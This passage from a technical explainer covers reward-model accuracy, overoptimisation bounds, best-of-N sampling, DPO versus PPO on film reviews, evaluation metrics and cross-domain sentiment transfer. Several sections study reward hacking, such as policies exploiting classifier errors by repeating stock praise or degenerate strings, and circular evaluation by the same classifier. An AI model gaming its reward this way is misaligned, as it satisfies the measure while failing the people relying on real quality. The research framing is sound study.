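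Removing any of these conditions limits the damage. If a reward model's scores for a prompt differ by at most R, the best policy can make a text at most e^(R/β) times as likely as before. With R = 1 and β = 1, C could rise from 1% to at most 2.7%. With β = 0.05, the limit is a factor of nearly 500 million, which is too large to offer any protection.

A reward model that is accurate on every text, rather than on average, also guarantees a policy close to the best one. *PoEM* (2026) shows that if the learned reward is always within ε of the true reward, apart from a constant for each prompt, its best policy is at most 2ε/β nats from the best policy for the true reward. A low enough average error would give the same guarantee, because a large error on any text would raise the average above that level. But how low the average must be depends on the rarest text that matters, and with some 10^113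 possible continuations, no experiment could confirm an error that small.

The bound by Tang and colleagues from the first section accounts for this by multiplying the average error by a measure of how far the policy has moved. In the original three-text example, the root-mean-square error is 1.00 and the multiplier is 9.42, which gives a bound of 9.42 points. This is essentially exact, since the reward model overestimates its policy's average reward by 9.42 points. Such bounds are often very loose, but this one becomes tight when nearly all the error is on one text and the policy moves to that text.

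In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead treat a learned reward as a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. They prove that a suitable penalty for departing from that behaviour gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. They recommend the χ² divergence over KL. For a single prompt, the χ² divergence is the average of (π/π_ref)² over texts sampled from the reference policy, minus 1. The policy that mostly writes C has a KL of 4.1 nats but a χ² divergence of 88, because squaring the ratio heavily penalises making one text 94 times as likely.

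Errors spread evenly over all texts do much less harm. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse a reward model whose score is the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If ρ is the correlation between score and true reward, the accuracy is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, and each extra point of score brings ρ² points of true reward on average. At 75% accuracy, an average of half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward, and at 90% it is nine tenths. Selecting for a higher score then never reduces the true reward on average, and researchers need to know little besides accuracy to judge the reward model. How useful accuracy is in practice therefore depends on whether real errors are more like this noise or more like the case of text C.

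### Selecting with the reward model

Best-of-N sampling shows what a reward model favours with little compute. The reference policy writes N continuations of a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Because the policy isn't trained, a bad result can't come from the training algorithm. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N sampling, because only the order of the scores matters.

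In the three-text example, the result depends heavily on N.

| N | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of C | 1% | 2% | 5% | 15% | 47% |
| Average true reward | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.55 | −0.42 |

When N is small, the reward model mostly helps by choosing B over A. As N grows, the samples become more likely to include C, and from N = 20 the result is worse than with no selection. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that, under some assumptions about the distribution of scores, the true reward has at most one turning point as N grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also note that rare misleading features typically appear only at large N.

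A good result at small N is therefore weak evidence about heavy training. Best-of-N moves the output about log N − (N − 1)/N nats from the reference policy, or only 1.8 nats for N = 16. Reaching the 10 nats of the fiction experiment would take an N of about 60,000.

### Does accuracy predict how good the policy will be?

Wen and colleagues tested this with ten reward models, all built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but each trained with a different share of its labels flipped. Each model served as the true reward in turn, with the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 combinations. They then optimised a policy against each model using best-of-N and PPO. To measure how much of the achievable gain the policy kept, they divided the gain in true reward from optimising the imperfect model by the gain from optimising the true reward directly.

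Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the share of the gain kept under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO, but models with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. Expected calibration error barely predicted this share, with correlations of 0.17 under best-of-N and 0.06 under PPO. This is to be expected, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and the PPO runs had no KL penalty to balance against the scale of the scores.

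In the same study, a reward model's accuracy on mathematics questions had a correlation of 0.61 with its best-of-N results on mathematics, while accuracy on chat, coding or safety questions had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34 with those results. This suggests measuring accuracy on the kind of text where the reward model will be used, although the pattern disappeared under PPO.

These correlations may be too optimistic for most purposes. The ten models differed mainly in how many of their labels were wrong, so their errors were probably more like the harmless noise described above than like text C. Reward models with different training data or different base models can have different blind spots, and accuracy may be less informative about them.

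Malik and colleagues compared a more varied set of 113 reward models. For best-of-16 sampling, a model's score on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the average result on other tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and similar skills. The score was a weaker guide to results with PPO. They trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, averaging about the same as the 60.3 that DPO reached on the same preference data.

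Some reward models with high benchmark scores improved the policy far less, if at all. This happened when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had learned from prompts unlike those used in PPO. The benchmark score didn't show the second problem, called prompt shift.

A high correlation is also easier to get when the reward models vary widely in quality. Almost any test can distinguish a terrible reward model from an excellent one, but users usually have to choose between several good ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the trained policy.

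### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues give another reason why accuracy is not enough. *Reward variance* is the variance of a reward model's scores over the texts that a policy writes for a prompt. If all the likely texts get nearly the same score, PPO and similar algorithms get almost no training signal, even if the texts are ranked perfectly. In the three-text example, scores of 0, 0.01 and −0.02 would rank every pair correctly, but the best policy at β = 1 would raise the true reward only from 0.475 to 0.478.

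Multiplying those scores by 100 would solve the problem. It is harder to fix a reward model that separates texts well in general but hardly distinguishes between those the current policy writes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The same reward model can produce a high variance for one policy and a low one for another, so no single ranking of reward models is right for every policy.

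They tested this with the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia, using a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They put all rewards on a common scale and trained several reward models on different mixtures of data. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. Its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the ordinary reward models, and training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own texts.

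The negative figure doesn't show that accuracy is harmful, because it comes from a handful of reward models, and the squeezed one was designed to be both accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Variance matters most early in training. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner when training used the learned reward models than when it used the true reward, and in some cases it may start to fall.

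### Newer attempts to improve on accuracy

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tried to modify accuracy so that it counts only the errors that matter. Their measure ignores cases where the reward model ranks a bad text above a better one but still scores the bad text below the policy's current average, because training will usually make that text less likely. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the modified measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did. Even so, no version of accuracy had a correlation above 0.4 with that gain, and some correlations were negative.

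Their theory also gives a reason to doubt that text C would take over in practice. A policy has to write a text before training can reinforce it, and Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that errors on sufficiently rare texts hardly affect a short run. Training would eventually reach the 94% in the example, but a real run may stop long before that. However, the guarantee only covers texts below a certain probability, and that threshold shrinks exponentially with training time. PPO can also reach very rare texts, at least without a KL penalty. In the fiction experiment, the policy trained without one ended up writing strings of "These These These", which the reference policy would practically never have written.

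*R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that scored similarly on three benchmarks. Both were generative, meaning that they write out a judgement instead of just giving a number. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general knowledge, science, coding and following instructions, while the other collapsed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own benchmark of individual users' preferences predicts best-of-N and PPO results much better than earlier benchmarks. Better test data may therefore help, though accuracy still seems useful for rejecting bad reward models rather than for choosing between good ones.

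### What a computable true reward adds

When the true reward is unknown, researchers usually have to train a policy and ask people to judge its output. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this test, like the training labels, relies on human approval, so the same mistakes can affect both.

Accuracy and calibration can be measured with only preference labels, and reward variance can be measured without them. Correlation with the true reward, squared error and Wen and colleagues' share of the achievable gain all require a true reward for every text. In a sentiment task, the classifier provides it. The studies with ArmoRM used that model's scores as the true reward for general helpfulness, but it is harder to say what a large reward model's helpfulness score measures than what a sentiment score measures.

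The most useful addition is probably measuring accuracy again on the policy's own texts as training proceeds. Human judges would have to label new pairs for every check, while a classifier can label thousands in minutes. In the three-text example, this check would show accuracy falling from 96% to 1% as the policy came to produce mostly C. In a new domain, it would also show researchers whether a reward model was wrong from the start or only after the policy had begun to exploit it.

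Some of these measures depend on how the experiment defines the true reward. Suppose the classifier gives one text a 99% chance of being positive and another 99.9%. If the true reward is the probability, the texts differ by only 0.009. If it is the log odds, as in the fiction experiment, they differ by 2.3. Pairwise accuracy is the same either way, but correlation and squared error can change a lot. Two sentiment experiments can therefore be compared on those two measures only if they define the true reward the same way.

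## How is the quality of the trained policy measured?

A policy's average reward is hard to interpret on its own, because almost any training method can raise it by letting the policy move further from the reference policy. Researchers therefore usually report reward together with the KL divergence between the two policies. They also check whether the text is still fluent and varied, which neither number measures directly.

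### The reward-KL frontier

A training method's *reward-KL frontier* is the highest ground-truth reward it reaches at each KL divergence from the reference policy. To plot it, researchers train several policies with the method, each with a different β or KL target. At regular intervals during training, each policy continues a set of test prompts, and these continuations give one point on the plot. The point's height is their average ground-truth reward. Its horizontal position is their average log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), which estimates the KL divergence. The frontier is the upper edge of all the points.

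In the example with three continuations of Pearl's scene, the reference policy is at 0 nats and a reward of −0.10. The best policy for β = 2 is at 0.20 nats and a reward of 0.68, and the best policy for β = 1 is at 0.74 nats and 1.41. The curve through the best policies for all values of β ends at 1.61 nats and a reward of 2, where the policy always writes the warm greeting. The slope at each point equals the β for which that policy is best. If reward rose by more than β per additional nat, moving further along the curve would increase reward minus penalty, so the policy would not be the best one for that β.

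Policies can lie on or below this curve, but not above it. Suppose training produced a policy that greets the visitors warmly 75% of the time, snaps at them 25% of the time and never asks their names. Its reward is 1.25 at a KL of 0.82 nats, so it has a higher KL than the best policy for β = 1 but a lower reward. Part of that KL comes from no longer asking the visitors' names, a harmless continuation that didn't need to be removed.

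For real text, researchers can estimate the ideal curve only at small KL, so they mostly compare methods with each other.

### DPO and PPO on film reviews

The best-known frontier of this kind comes from a 2023 experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 large on 150,000 preference pairs. The prompts were the first 2 to 8 tokens of IMDb film reviews. The same sentiment classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, labelled the pairs and scored the trained policies.

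The comparison covered 22 runs. PPO used KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and DPO used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. The researchers measured reward and KL every 100 training steps. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model's.

PPO's result was therefore due at least partly to poor optimisation, as in the fiction experiment, where longer training brought PPO closer to the optimum. The result is good evidence that DPO was easier to get working, but weaker evidence that it is the better algorithm. Each method was tried with only a few settings, and the paper doesn't mention repeating the DPO or PPO runs with different random seeds.

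Later work has not settled whether PPO or DPO performs better. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports scores of 0.626 for PPO and 0.617 for DPO on the same task, the reverse of the 2023 order. However, its table's rows for PPO and for the model before preference training match, to rounding, results that *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) reported for a much smaller GPT-2. The two methods were probably never run side by side, so the difference of 0.009 is very weak evidence that PPO is better. *Cal-DPO* also cites two studies in which DPO was more vulnerable than PPO to responses unlike its training data.

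Other researchers have tried to outperform DPO without including PPO in the comparison. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose new loss functions and tested the most promising ones on film reviews. One of them, DiscoPOP, reached a somewhat higher reward than DPO at low values of β.

Their experiment also shows that a method can have an excellent frontier and still fail at a third of its settings. They trained at nine values of β but plotted only the six at which training converged. At β = 0.01, DiscoPOP got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, with an average reward of about 0.15, and at 2.5 and above the model collapsed.

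Lu and colleagues also report that KL rose at the higher plotted values of β for both DPO and DiscoPOP, although the formula for the best policy implies that it should fall. This is probably because the classifier's labels contain no noise, so the DPO loss can keep falling whatever β is, and the final KL depends on how long and how fast the policy trains. Two DPO runs with the same β may therefore end at different KLs, so researchers have to measure KL rather than infer it from β.

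### Reward against fluency

Researchers use separate measures of fluency and variety to check whether a policy's text has become worse. Ramamurthy and colleagues reported several for one film-review task. A 117-million-parameter GPT-2 read up to 64 tokens of a review and wrote 48 more. The reward was the score of a DistilBERT classifier trained on labelled film reviews. They trained GPT-2 using PPO with three KL targets and without a KL penalty, using five random seeds for each setting.

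| Policy | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Distinct bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.294 |
| Fine-tuned on positive reviews | 0.539 | 35.5 | 0.312 |
| PPO, KL target 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 0.297 |
| PPO, KL target 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 0.286 |
| PPO, KL target 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.278 |
| PPO, no KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.197 |

The targets are much smaller than the values of 3 to 12 in the DPO experiment, apparently because they are per token. A target of 0.1 per token would be about 4.8 nats over 48 tokens.

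*Perplexity* measures how poorly a separate language model predicts a text. It is e raised to the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability that the model gives each token. Lower values mean more predictable text. *Distinct bigrams* is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number, so it falls when a policy repeats itself.

Without the penalty, the sentiment score rose sharply and the other two measures got worse. The policy had learned to insert phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about. When continuing a review of Ingmar Bergman's war film *Shame*, it wrote "I highly recommend these movies!" three times.

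Perplexity alone may not reveal such a failure. When the reference policy scores the text, the average of −log p over whole texts equals the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy plus the entropy of the trained policy's output, which measures how varied that output is. A policy can therefore lower its perplexity by becoming repetitive, even as it moves away from the reference policy. If each continuation in Pearl's scene is treated as one unit, the reference policy's own output has a perplexity of 2.80. A policy that always made the constable snap would have the lowest possible perplexity, 2.00, despite having the worst reward and no variety.

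The same thing happens with real text. In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) compared ways of steering a model while it writes, without further training. On film reviews, ordinary sampling had a perplexity of 21.2, while beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, had 4.0. In a similar test on toxic text, they found that beam search's low perplexity came from repetition.

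Perplexities from different papers aren't comparable either. Ramamurthy and colleagues scored text with GPT-2, Ahmed and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-2 XL. Before any steering, the models in these studies had perplexities of 32.2, 21.2 and 11.3 respectively. The prompts and the models that generated the text also differed, so a perplexity of 33 in one paper and 15 in another may not reflect a difference in fluency.

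Diversity has the opposite weakness, because a stream of random words would score very well on it. Ramamurthy and colleagues also varied PPO's discount factor, which sets how much a reward at the end of a text counts for its earlier tokens. With no discounting, perplexity rose to 41.0, compared with 33.5 at a discount factor of 0.95. Diversity alone would not have revealed this deterioration, since distinct bigrams stayed at 0.295, almost exactly the untrained model's value. The discount factor, which many papers would mention only in an appendix, therefore affected perplexity about as much as removing the KL penalty did.

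### Human judges, model judges and temperature

People can judge fluency directly. Ramamurthy and colleagues had three people rate each of 100 continuations per policy. Average coherence was 3.60 for untrained GPT-2, 3.46 for PPO with the KL penalty, 3.16 for PPO without it, and 4.13 for human-written continuations. The raters' agreement on the models' text was low, with Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) between 0.12 and 0.22.

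The fall from 3.46 to 3.16 seems small for a policy that recommends every film in the same words. Raters who see one continuation at a time can't easily notice that hundreds of others contain the same sentence, so diversity measures are better for detecting this repetition.

For tasks without a computable reward, researchers often ask a stronger language model to compare outputs. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge summaries of Reddit posts and found that the winner depended on the prompt's wording. DPO beat PPO 47% of the time when GPT-4 had to pick the summary that better covered the important points, and 54% when the prompt also asked for concision. People preferred DPO 58% of the time, so the researchers chose the second prompt because its results were closer. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of individual comparisons, while people agreed with each other on 65%.

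The result also depends on how text is sampled from the policy. Sampling at *temperature* T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature of 0 always picks the most likely token. In the summary test, DPO won about 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries at temperature 0, and PPO won 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the model before any fine-tuning, while DPO's fell much less.

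Lowering the sampling temperature can change a policy's output much as training does. If a temperature of 0.5 were applied to whole continuations in Pearl's scene, the best policy for β = 1 would write the warm greeting 95% of the time instead of 75%. Its reward would rise from 1.41 to 1.88 and its KL from 0.74 to 1.34 nats. The same temperature would make the reference policy worse, because its most likely continuation is the one in which the constable snaps. A frontier measured at temperature 1 may therefore not describe the text that users see at a lower temperature.

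### The likelihood test

Some experiments on transfer between domains, including Jia's, use a test that needs no generated text. The researcher takes preference pairs from the new domain and computes, for each text,

(1/n) × log π(y|x), where n is the number of tokens in y.

The policy passes the test on a pair if the preferred text has the higher value. Without dividing by the token count n, the comparison would favour short texts, because every extra token lowers the total log-probability.

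This test takes little compute, and if the pairs are reviews that people wrote, star ratings can supply the labels, so nobody has to judge generated text. But passing it doesn't show that the policy writes better text, since the policy didn't write either text in a pair and may be very unlikely to write anything like them.

The preferred text can even become less likely during training. Xiao and colleagues tracked DPO on summaries and on general chatbot data. The preferred responses ended up less probable than before training, but the gap between them and the rejected responses kept growing because the rejected ones fell faster. Suppose training cuts the probability of the warm greeting from 0.20 to 0.10 and that of the snap from 0.50 to 0.01. The policy now passes the test on this pair, yet it writes the greeting half as often, and 0.59 of its probability has moved to other texts, which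 the test does not examine.

In an extreme case, Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline called unlikelihood training, which simply raises the probability of preferred texts and lowers that of rejected ones. This is nearly the same as training for the test, but the baseline's summaries of Reddit posts consisted mostly of the word "when". They left it out of their summary and dialogue comparisons because its output there was generally meaningless.

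A good policy can also fail the likelihood test, because its likelihoods depend on the reference policy's probabilities as well as on what it learned from preferences. In Pearl's scene, the best policy for β = 2 gives the snap a probability of 0.264 and the neutral question 0.262, so it ranks that pair wrongly if the texts are equally long. The reference policy gave the snap a much higher probability than the question, and training has not quite overcome this difference. Dividing the policy's probabilities by the reference policy's, as DPO's implicit reward does, ranks all three continuations correctly.

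Even accuracy that takes the reference policy into account may be a poor guide to output quality. In the chatbot experiments by Lu and colleagues, DiscoPOP had the lowest accuracy on held-out preference pairs of the four losses they plotted, but it scored 7.92 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions marked by GPT-4, against 7.89 for DPO. That difference is too small to show that DiscoPOP is better, but its low accuracy evidently didn't lower its score much.

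### Who judges the policy?

Most sentiment experiments use closely related classifiers to train the policy and to score it.

| Study | Source of the reward | Judge of the policy | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramamurthy and colleagues | DistilBERT trained on film reviews | The same classifier, plus people | Film reviews |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pairs labelled by a RoBERTa classifier | The same classifier | Film reviews |
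| Cao and colleagues | DistilBERT trained on film reviews, plus a language model's comments | A separate classifier | Web pages |
| Lu and colleagues | Ready-made pairs scored by a sentiment classifier | The RoBERTa classifier from the DPO experiment | Film reviews |
| Xiao and colleagues | Classifier trained on film reviews | The trained reward model | Film reviews |
| Ahmed and colleagues | BERT-type classifier trained on film reviews | The same classifier | Film reviews |

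This is harmless if researchers only want to know which algorithm best optimises a given score, as Rafailov and colleagues did. But using the same result as evidence that the reviews became more positive is circular, because the policy may have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes, as the fiction policy did when it wrote "These These These".

The circularity is clearest in Ahmed and colleagues' work, which uses the classifier's gradients to choose each token and then treats the same classifier's score as a "ground truth" measure of sentiment. The average score rose from 57.1 with ordinary sampling to 93.1 with their method, which shows that the steering worked on that classifier. The method's advantage over best-of-N sampling is hard to judge because the paper's text and table give very different figures for best-of-N.

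Scoring a policy with its learned reward model, as Xiao and colleagues did, is riskier still, because it can't detect overoptimisation. In the earlier example where a reward model overrated text C, the trained policy would score 7.58 by that model and −1.84 by the true reward.

A second classifier trained on the same reviews is only slightly more independent, since it will probably share many of the first one's errors. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained PPO against classifiers built from 10%, 50% and all of the labelled reviews, and scored the policies with a classifier trained on the full set. The sentiment scores were 0.598, 0.593 and 0.605, which differ by less than the variation between seeds. The experiment can't show whether a tenth of the labels was enough, or whether the small classifier did well partly because it was trained on some of the same reviews as the scoring classifier.

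Their human ratings are a better check. They had people rate the sentiment of text from eight models, including some trained with NLPO, a variant of PPO that rules out unlikely tokens. The human ratings put the models in the same order as the classifier's scores, except that two adjacent models swapped places. PPO without the KL penalty, for example, rose from 3.58 to 4.36 on the human scale. The gains in sentiment were therefore real, at least for film reviews, which the classifier was trained to classify. This doesn't show that people and the classifier would also agree on text about kitchen products.

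In nearly all of these experiments, the training reviews, the prompts and the judge come from one domain. The experiments compare algorithms but provide little evidence of whether a reward model transfers to other domains. Using a reward model from another domain doesn't by itself test transfer. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, steered sentiment with a reward model trained on Amazon product reviews, but they were testing whether a more efficient design could match a more flexible one.

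Cao and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on the openings of film reviews and tested it on openings from web pages. Training raised the share of positive continuations from 50.0% to 95.6% on neutral openings, and from 0% to 59.1% on openings that GPT-2 had always continued negatively. The effect of training therefore extended beyond film reviews. But the reward came from both the film-review classifier and GPT-3.5, which marked positive and negative phrases during training. Although the model that judged the continuations was separate, it was also trained on film reviews, using sentences from the SST-2 dataset.

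## Why should a reward learned on one kind of review work on another?

A reward model for sentiment does almost the same job as a sentiment classifier, and researchers have spent nearly twenty years measuring how well classifiers trained on one kind of review work on another. *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) introduced the Amazon reviews that much of this work uses. The usual version covers books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with 1,000 positive reviews, 1,000 negative ones and many thousands of unlabelled ones in each domain. The labels come from the reviewers' star ratings. Four or five stars count as positive, one or two count as negative, and the set excludes three-star reviews.

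### Shared words and local words

Some words, such as "excellent" and "terrible", express the same sentiment in any review, whether of a novel or a kettle. Other words matter in only one domain. A classifier trained on book reviews will give "page-turner" a high weight, but it is unlikely to learn anything about "leaks", which is enough to mark many kitchen reviews as negative. A few words even have opposite sentiments in different domains, such as "lightweight", which is praise for a phone but a complaint about a film.

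Shared words can also mislead. One reviewer in the kitchen set loves the way a deep fryer cooks but is sending it back because the lid won't stay closed. Another says a salad spinner looks great and is easy to spin but complains that the lettuce comes out wet. A classifier that has learned only the shared words would probably call both reviews positive.

Unlabelled reviews from the new domain can help with words specific to that domain. Structural correspondence learning, which Blitzer and colleagues adapted for sentiment, starts from "pivot" words that are common in both domains, such as "excellent" and "terrible". It then learns to predict whether each pivot appears in a review from the rest of the review. If "hackneyed" in book reviews and "leaks" in kitchen reviews both make "terrible" more likely, the method gives them similar representations, so what the classifier learns about "hackneyed"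 also applies to "leaks". *Adaptive Semi-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Classification* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "hilarious" for films and "tasty" for restaurants, which have little in common except that both occur with "good".

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do after such a move. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

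target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ.

The source error is the share of texts that the classifier gets wrong in the domain where it learned. Two classifiers of the type in use may disagree on a larger share of texts in one domain than in the other, and the divergence d is twice the largest possible difference between those shares. The term λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier of that type can reach.

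The proof compares the trained classifier with the one that reaches λ, called the joint classifier here. The trained classifier's target error is at most the joint classifier's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on target texts. That rate is at most ½ d higher than their rate of disagreement on source texts, which is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

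To illustrate the terms, suppose every review contains exactly one word that indicates its sentiment, and a classifier can label each of these words either positive or negative.

| Telling word | Book reviews | Kitchen reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ("excellent", "terrible") | 70% | 60% |
| Books only ("page-turner", "hackneyed") | 30% | 0% |
| Kitchen only ("sturdy", "leaks") | 0% | 40% |

A classifier that has learned all the words in book reviews has zero source error. One classifier could know every word in the table, so λ is also zero. The largest gap in disagreement comes from two classifiers that differ on all the kitchen-only words and no others. They disagree on 40% of kitchen reviews and no book reviews, so ½ d is 0.40 and the target error is at most 40%. If the book classifier guesses at the words it doesn't know, it gets 20% of kitchen reviews wrong, and it would reach 40% only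 if every guess were wrong.

Now suppose that the sentiment of 5% of the reviews in each domain depends on a word like "lightweight", which is positive for phones and negative for films. A classifier that treats the word the same way everywhere must get those reviews wrong in one of the domains, so λ rises to 0.05. A classifier that also uses the surrounding words can avoid these errors, because those words indicate whether the review is about a phone or a film.

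λ is small for sentiment. Ben-David and colleagues reason that one classifier could give high weight to all positive words and low weight to all negative ones, whatever the product, and they treat λ as negligible for the Amazon reviews. Goal shift would increase λ, however similar the texts are. Unlabelled text can't show whether λ is small because measuring it takes labels from both domains, and researchers with enough of those labels wouldn't need transfer.

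The divergence is easier to estimate. Researchers train a classifier to tell the two domains apart and convert its error rate e into a distance, 2(1 − 2e). An error rate of 50%, which is no better than guessing, gives a distance of 0, and an error rate of 5% gives 1.8. Ben-David and colleagues used a similar method with apparel reviews as the target and found that more distant source domains led to higher error. But for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above one half, so the bound allowed an error rate worse than chance. The bound is more useful for choosing between source domains than for guaranteeing that any of them will work.

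The theory also implies that labels from another domain stop helping once there are enough from the target domain. For a total divergence of 0.715 and a linear classifier that uses 1,600 words and phrases, Ben-David and colleagues calculate that this happens at about 3,130 labelled target reviews. Beyond that point, source reviews would only add bias, however many there were. In their experiments, too, it was best to ignore the other domain once there were enough apparel labels.

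### How well classifiers transfer in practice

The table gives accuracy on the Amazon set for five methods. The first three rows come from *Unsupervised and Interpretable Domain Adaptation to Rapidly Filter Tweets for Emergency Services* (Krishnan, Purohit and Rangwala, 2020), which used the reviews to check its methods before applying them to tweets about disasters. The last two come from *UDALM* (Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2021). "Near" is the average over the four transfers between books and DVDs or between electronics and kitchen goods, and "far" is the average over the other eight.

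| Method | DVDs to electronics | Electronics to kitchen | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 72.5% | 81.9% | 81.1% | 75.1% |
| BiLSTM, a recurrent neural network | 83.7% | 89.0% | 86.2% | 82.1% |
| HATN, which also uses unlabelled target reviews | 86.3% | 90.1% | 88.5% | 85.6% |
| BERT, trained on source labels only | 88.7% | 93.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| UDALM, which is BERT plus unlabelled target reviews | 92.3% | 94.4% | 92.7% | 91.3% |

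Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, does much better than guessing even on far transfers, but it scores six points lower on them than on near ones. BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, drops only 2.5 points. The two studies used different samples of reviews, so small differences between the upper and lower rows mean little. The comparison probably understates BERT's advantage, since BERT had at most 2,000 labelled reviews per domain, while Krishnan and colleagues had 6,000.

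These figures don't measure how much accuracy is lost by changing domain, because some domains are harder than others even for a classifier trained on them. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015) compares logistic regression classifiers trained on the source domain with ones trained on the target domain, using a larger sample of the same reviews. Their error rates differed by up to 10 percentage points.

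*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) reports similar figures for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. It uses F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. All values are averages over eight random seeds.

| Trained on | Film reviews | Amazon reviews | Hotel reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.829 | 0.622 |
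| Amazon reviews | 0.909 | 0.954 | 0.905 | 0.710 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.749 | 0.873 | 0.967 | 0.709 |
| Tweets | 0.819 | 0.890 | 0.881 | 0.856 |

A model trained on Amazon reviews loses only 2.4 points on film reviews compared with one trained on film reviews, but nearly 15 on tweets. So pretraining almost closes the gap between some kinds of review, but a large gap remains when the form of the text also changes.

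Direction also matters. Moving from films to hotels gives 0.829, while moving from hotels to films gives 0.749. The bound can't explain this difference, because its divergence and λ are the same in both directions, and the hotel model even scores better in its own domain. Perhaps film reviewers write about a wider range of things than hotel guests do, but we can't confirm that from these scores alone.

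More recent models can classify sentiment well without the researchers training them to do it. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) asked two small Qwen2.5 models whether each of 20,000 Amazon reviews was positive or negative. The model with half a billion parameters was right about 92% of the time, and the one with three billion about 94%.

### Does domain adaptation still help?

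Before pretrained models were common, much research tried to make the two domains look alike to the classifier. In *domain-adversarial training*, a second classifier is trained to predict which domain a text came from, while the main network learns features that make this difficult. This is meant to shrink the divergence in the bound.

When Karouzos and colleagues added adversarial training to BERT, it averaged 87.7% over the twelve transfers, even after careful tuning, compared with 89.9% for BERT trained on source labels alone. UDALM reached 91.7%. It learns sentiment from source labels while continuing BERT's original pretraining task, predicting hidden words, on unlabelled target reviews. Adversarial training reduced the distance between domains far more than UDALM, which barely changed it.

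This is compatible with the finding that distance predicted the error on apparel, because the two studies varied different things. Ben-David and colleagues changed the source domain and kept the features fixed, while Karouzos and colleagues kept the domains fixed and changed the features, which can also change λ. In the worst case, a network might give positive book reviews the same features as negative kitchen reviews, and negative book reviews the same features as positive kitchen reviews. The domains would then look identical and d would be zero, but a classifier that labelled every book review correctly would label every kitchen review incorrectly. Here λ is 1, and the bound allows a target error of 100%.

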